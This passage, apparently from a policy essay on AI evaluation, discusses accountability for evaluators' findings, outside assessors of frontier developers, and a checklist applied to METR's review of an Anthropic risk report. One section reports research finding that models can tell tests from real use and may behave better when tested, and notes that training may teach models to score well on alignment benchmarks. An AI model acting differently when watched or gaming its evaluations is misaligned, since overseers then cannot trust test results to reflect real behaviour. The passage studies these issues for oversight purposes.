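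To create that obligation, Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make a senior employee formally accountable for responding to findings, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and list the recommendations that the company hasn't yet addressed. The developer would publish a follow-up report with the recommendations it intends to adopt and a plan for adopting them, then report its progress. A developer could still refuse to make a change, but it would have to do so openly. These reports would also make it much easier for the Belfer Center's researchers to tell whether a company had fixed a problem privately or done nothing.

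OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

Buyers of ordinary products may have more power than any of these evaluators. The housing association can write a maximum miss rate into its contract and leave if a retest exceeds it, so Larkfield could lose a customer over a bad result even if no regulator hears about it.

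### Whether tests keep up with models

Even a company that acts on every finding can miss serious faults if the tests don't reveal them. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that frontier models can already tell tests from real use very reliably, and that some reason about how to respond. A model might then behave better in a test than with a customer.

In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but that models tended to answer apparent employees of AI laboratories more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this is no longer visible in newer models. Evaluators may therefore learn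 less from reasoning traces than they used to.

Chiodo recommends sampling a model's behaviour when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Steinhardt objects that sampling random conversations doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are probably right, which is a reason to use planned tests before a release and monitoring afterwards. Cotra similarly questions the alignment benchmarks that developers publish, because training may simply have taught models to do well on them.

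These doubts matter most for tests of whether a model would misbehave if it could. They matter less when an evaluator counts missed gas leaks, because the evaluator can use old requests from real tenants, which look just like the software's normal work.

### A checklist for reading a published evaluation

A score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test came about and who used the result. *Audit Cards* (2025) argues that audits work only if the evaluations behind them are rigorous and influence decisions. A reader can check much of this with five questions, although published reports often lack some of the answers. Brundage and colleagues note that system cards often omit details of method, and that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risk.

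The fourth question, what would have counted as failure, is the easiest for companies to avoid. The Future of Life Institute observed in July that even the more detailed safety frameworks from leading developers sometimes lack numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions. A company without a threshold can describe almost any result as acceptable, and nobody has to act on a bad result if it's unclear who has the authority to decide.

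METR's review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a useful example because METR disagreed with part of it.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for METR's review of 5 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | Whoever sets the scope can steer it away from awkward subjects | METR did it as part of a wider assessment that relied on access from Anthropic. It took no payment but used free tokens |
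| What is missing? | The worst result may be in the gap | It covers one section of the risk report. METR describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
| Which version did it cover? | The product may have changed since | Anthropic's models as of 15 July, about 16 weeks before publication |
| What would have counted as failure? | Without a limit, any result can pass | Crossing Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up its own development |
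| What happened next? | A finding that nobody acts on protects nobody | Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold |

The first four answers are fairly good. The redactions weakened this assessment less than the companion one, where METR lost most of its best evidence. The age of the models is a bigger weakness, because METR was measuring how quickly Anthropic's models improve, and 16 weeks is a long time at that pace.

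The last answer is less clear than it looks. METR had thought it plausible that the July models were already past the threshold. Within a week, Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view by saying it had met the threshold, but it gave a different reason. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it cited "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current ones. Announcing that a threshold has been met is not a mitigation either, and under the Belfer Center's rules, METR's finding would count as answered only if Anthropic also published a specific safeguard and credited the finding for it.
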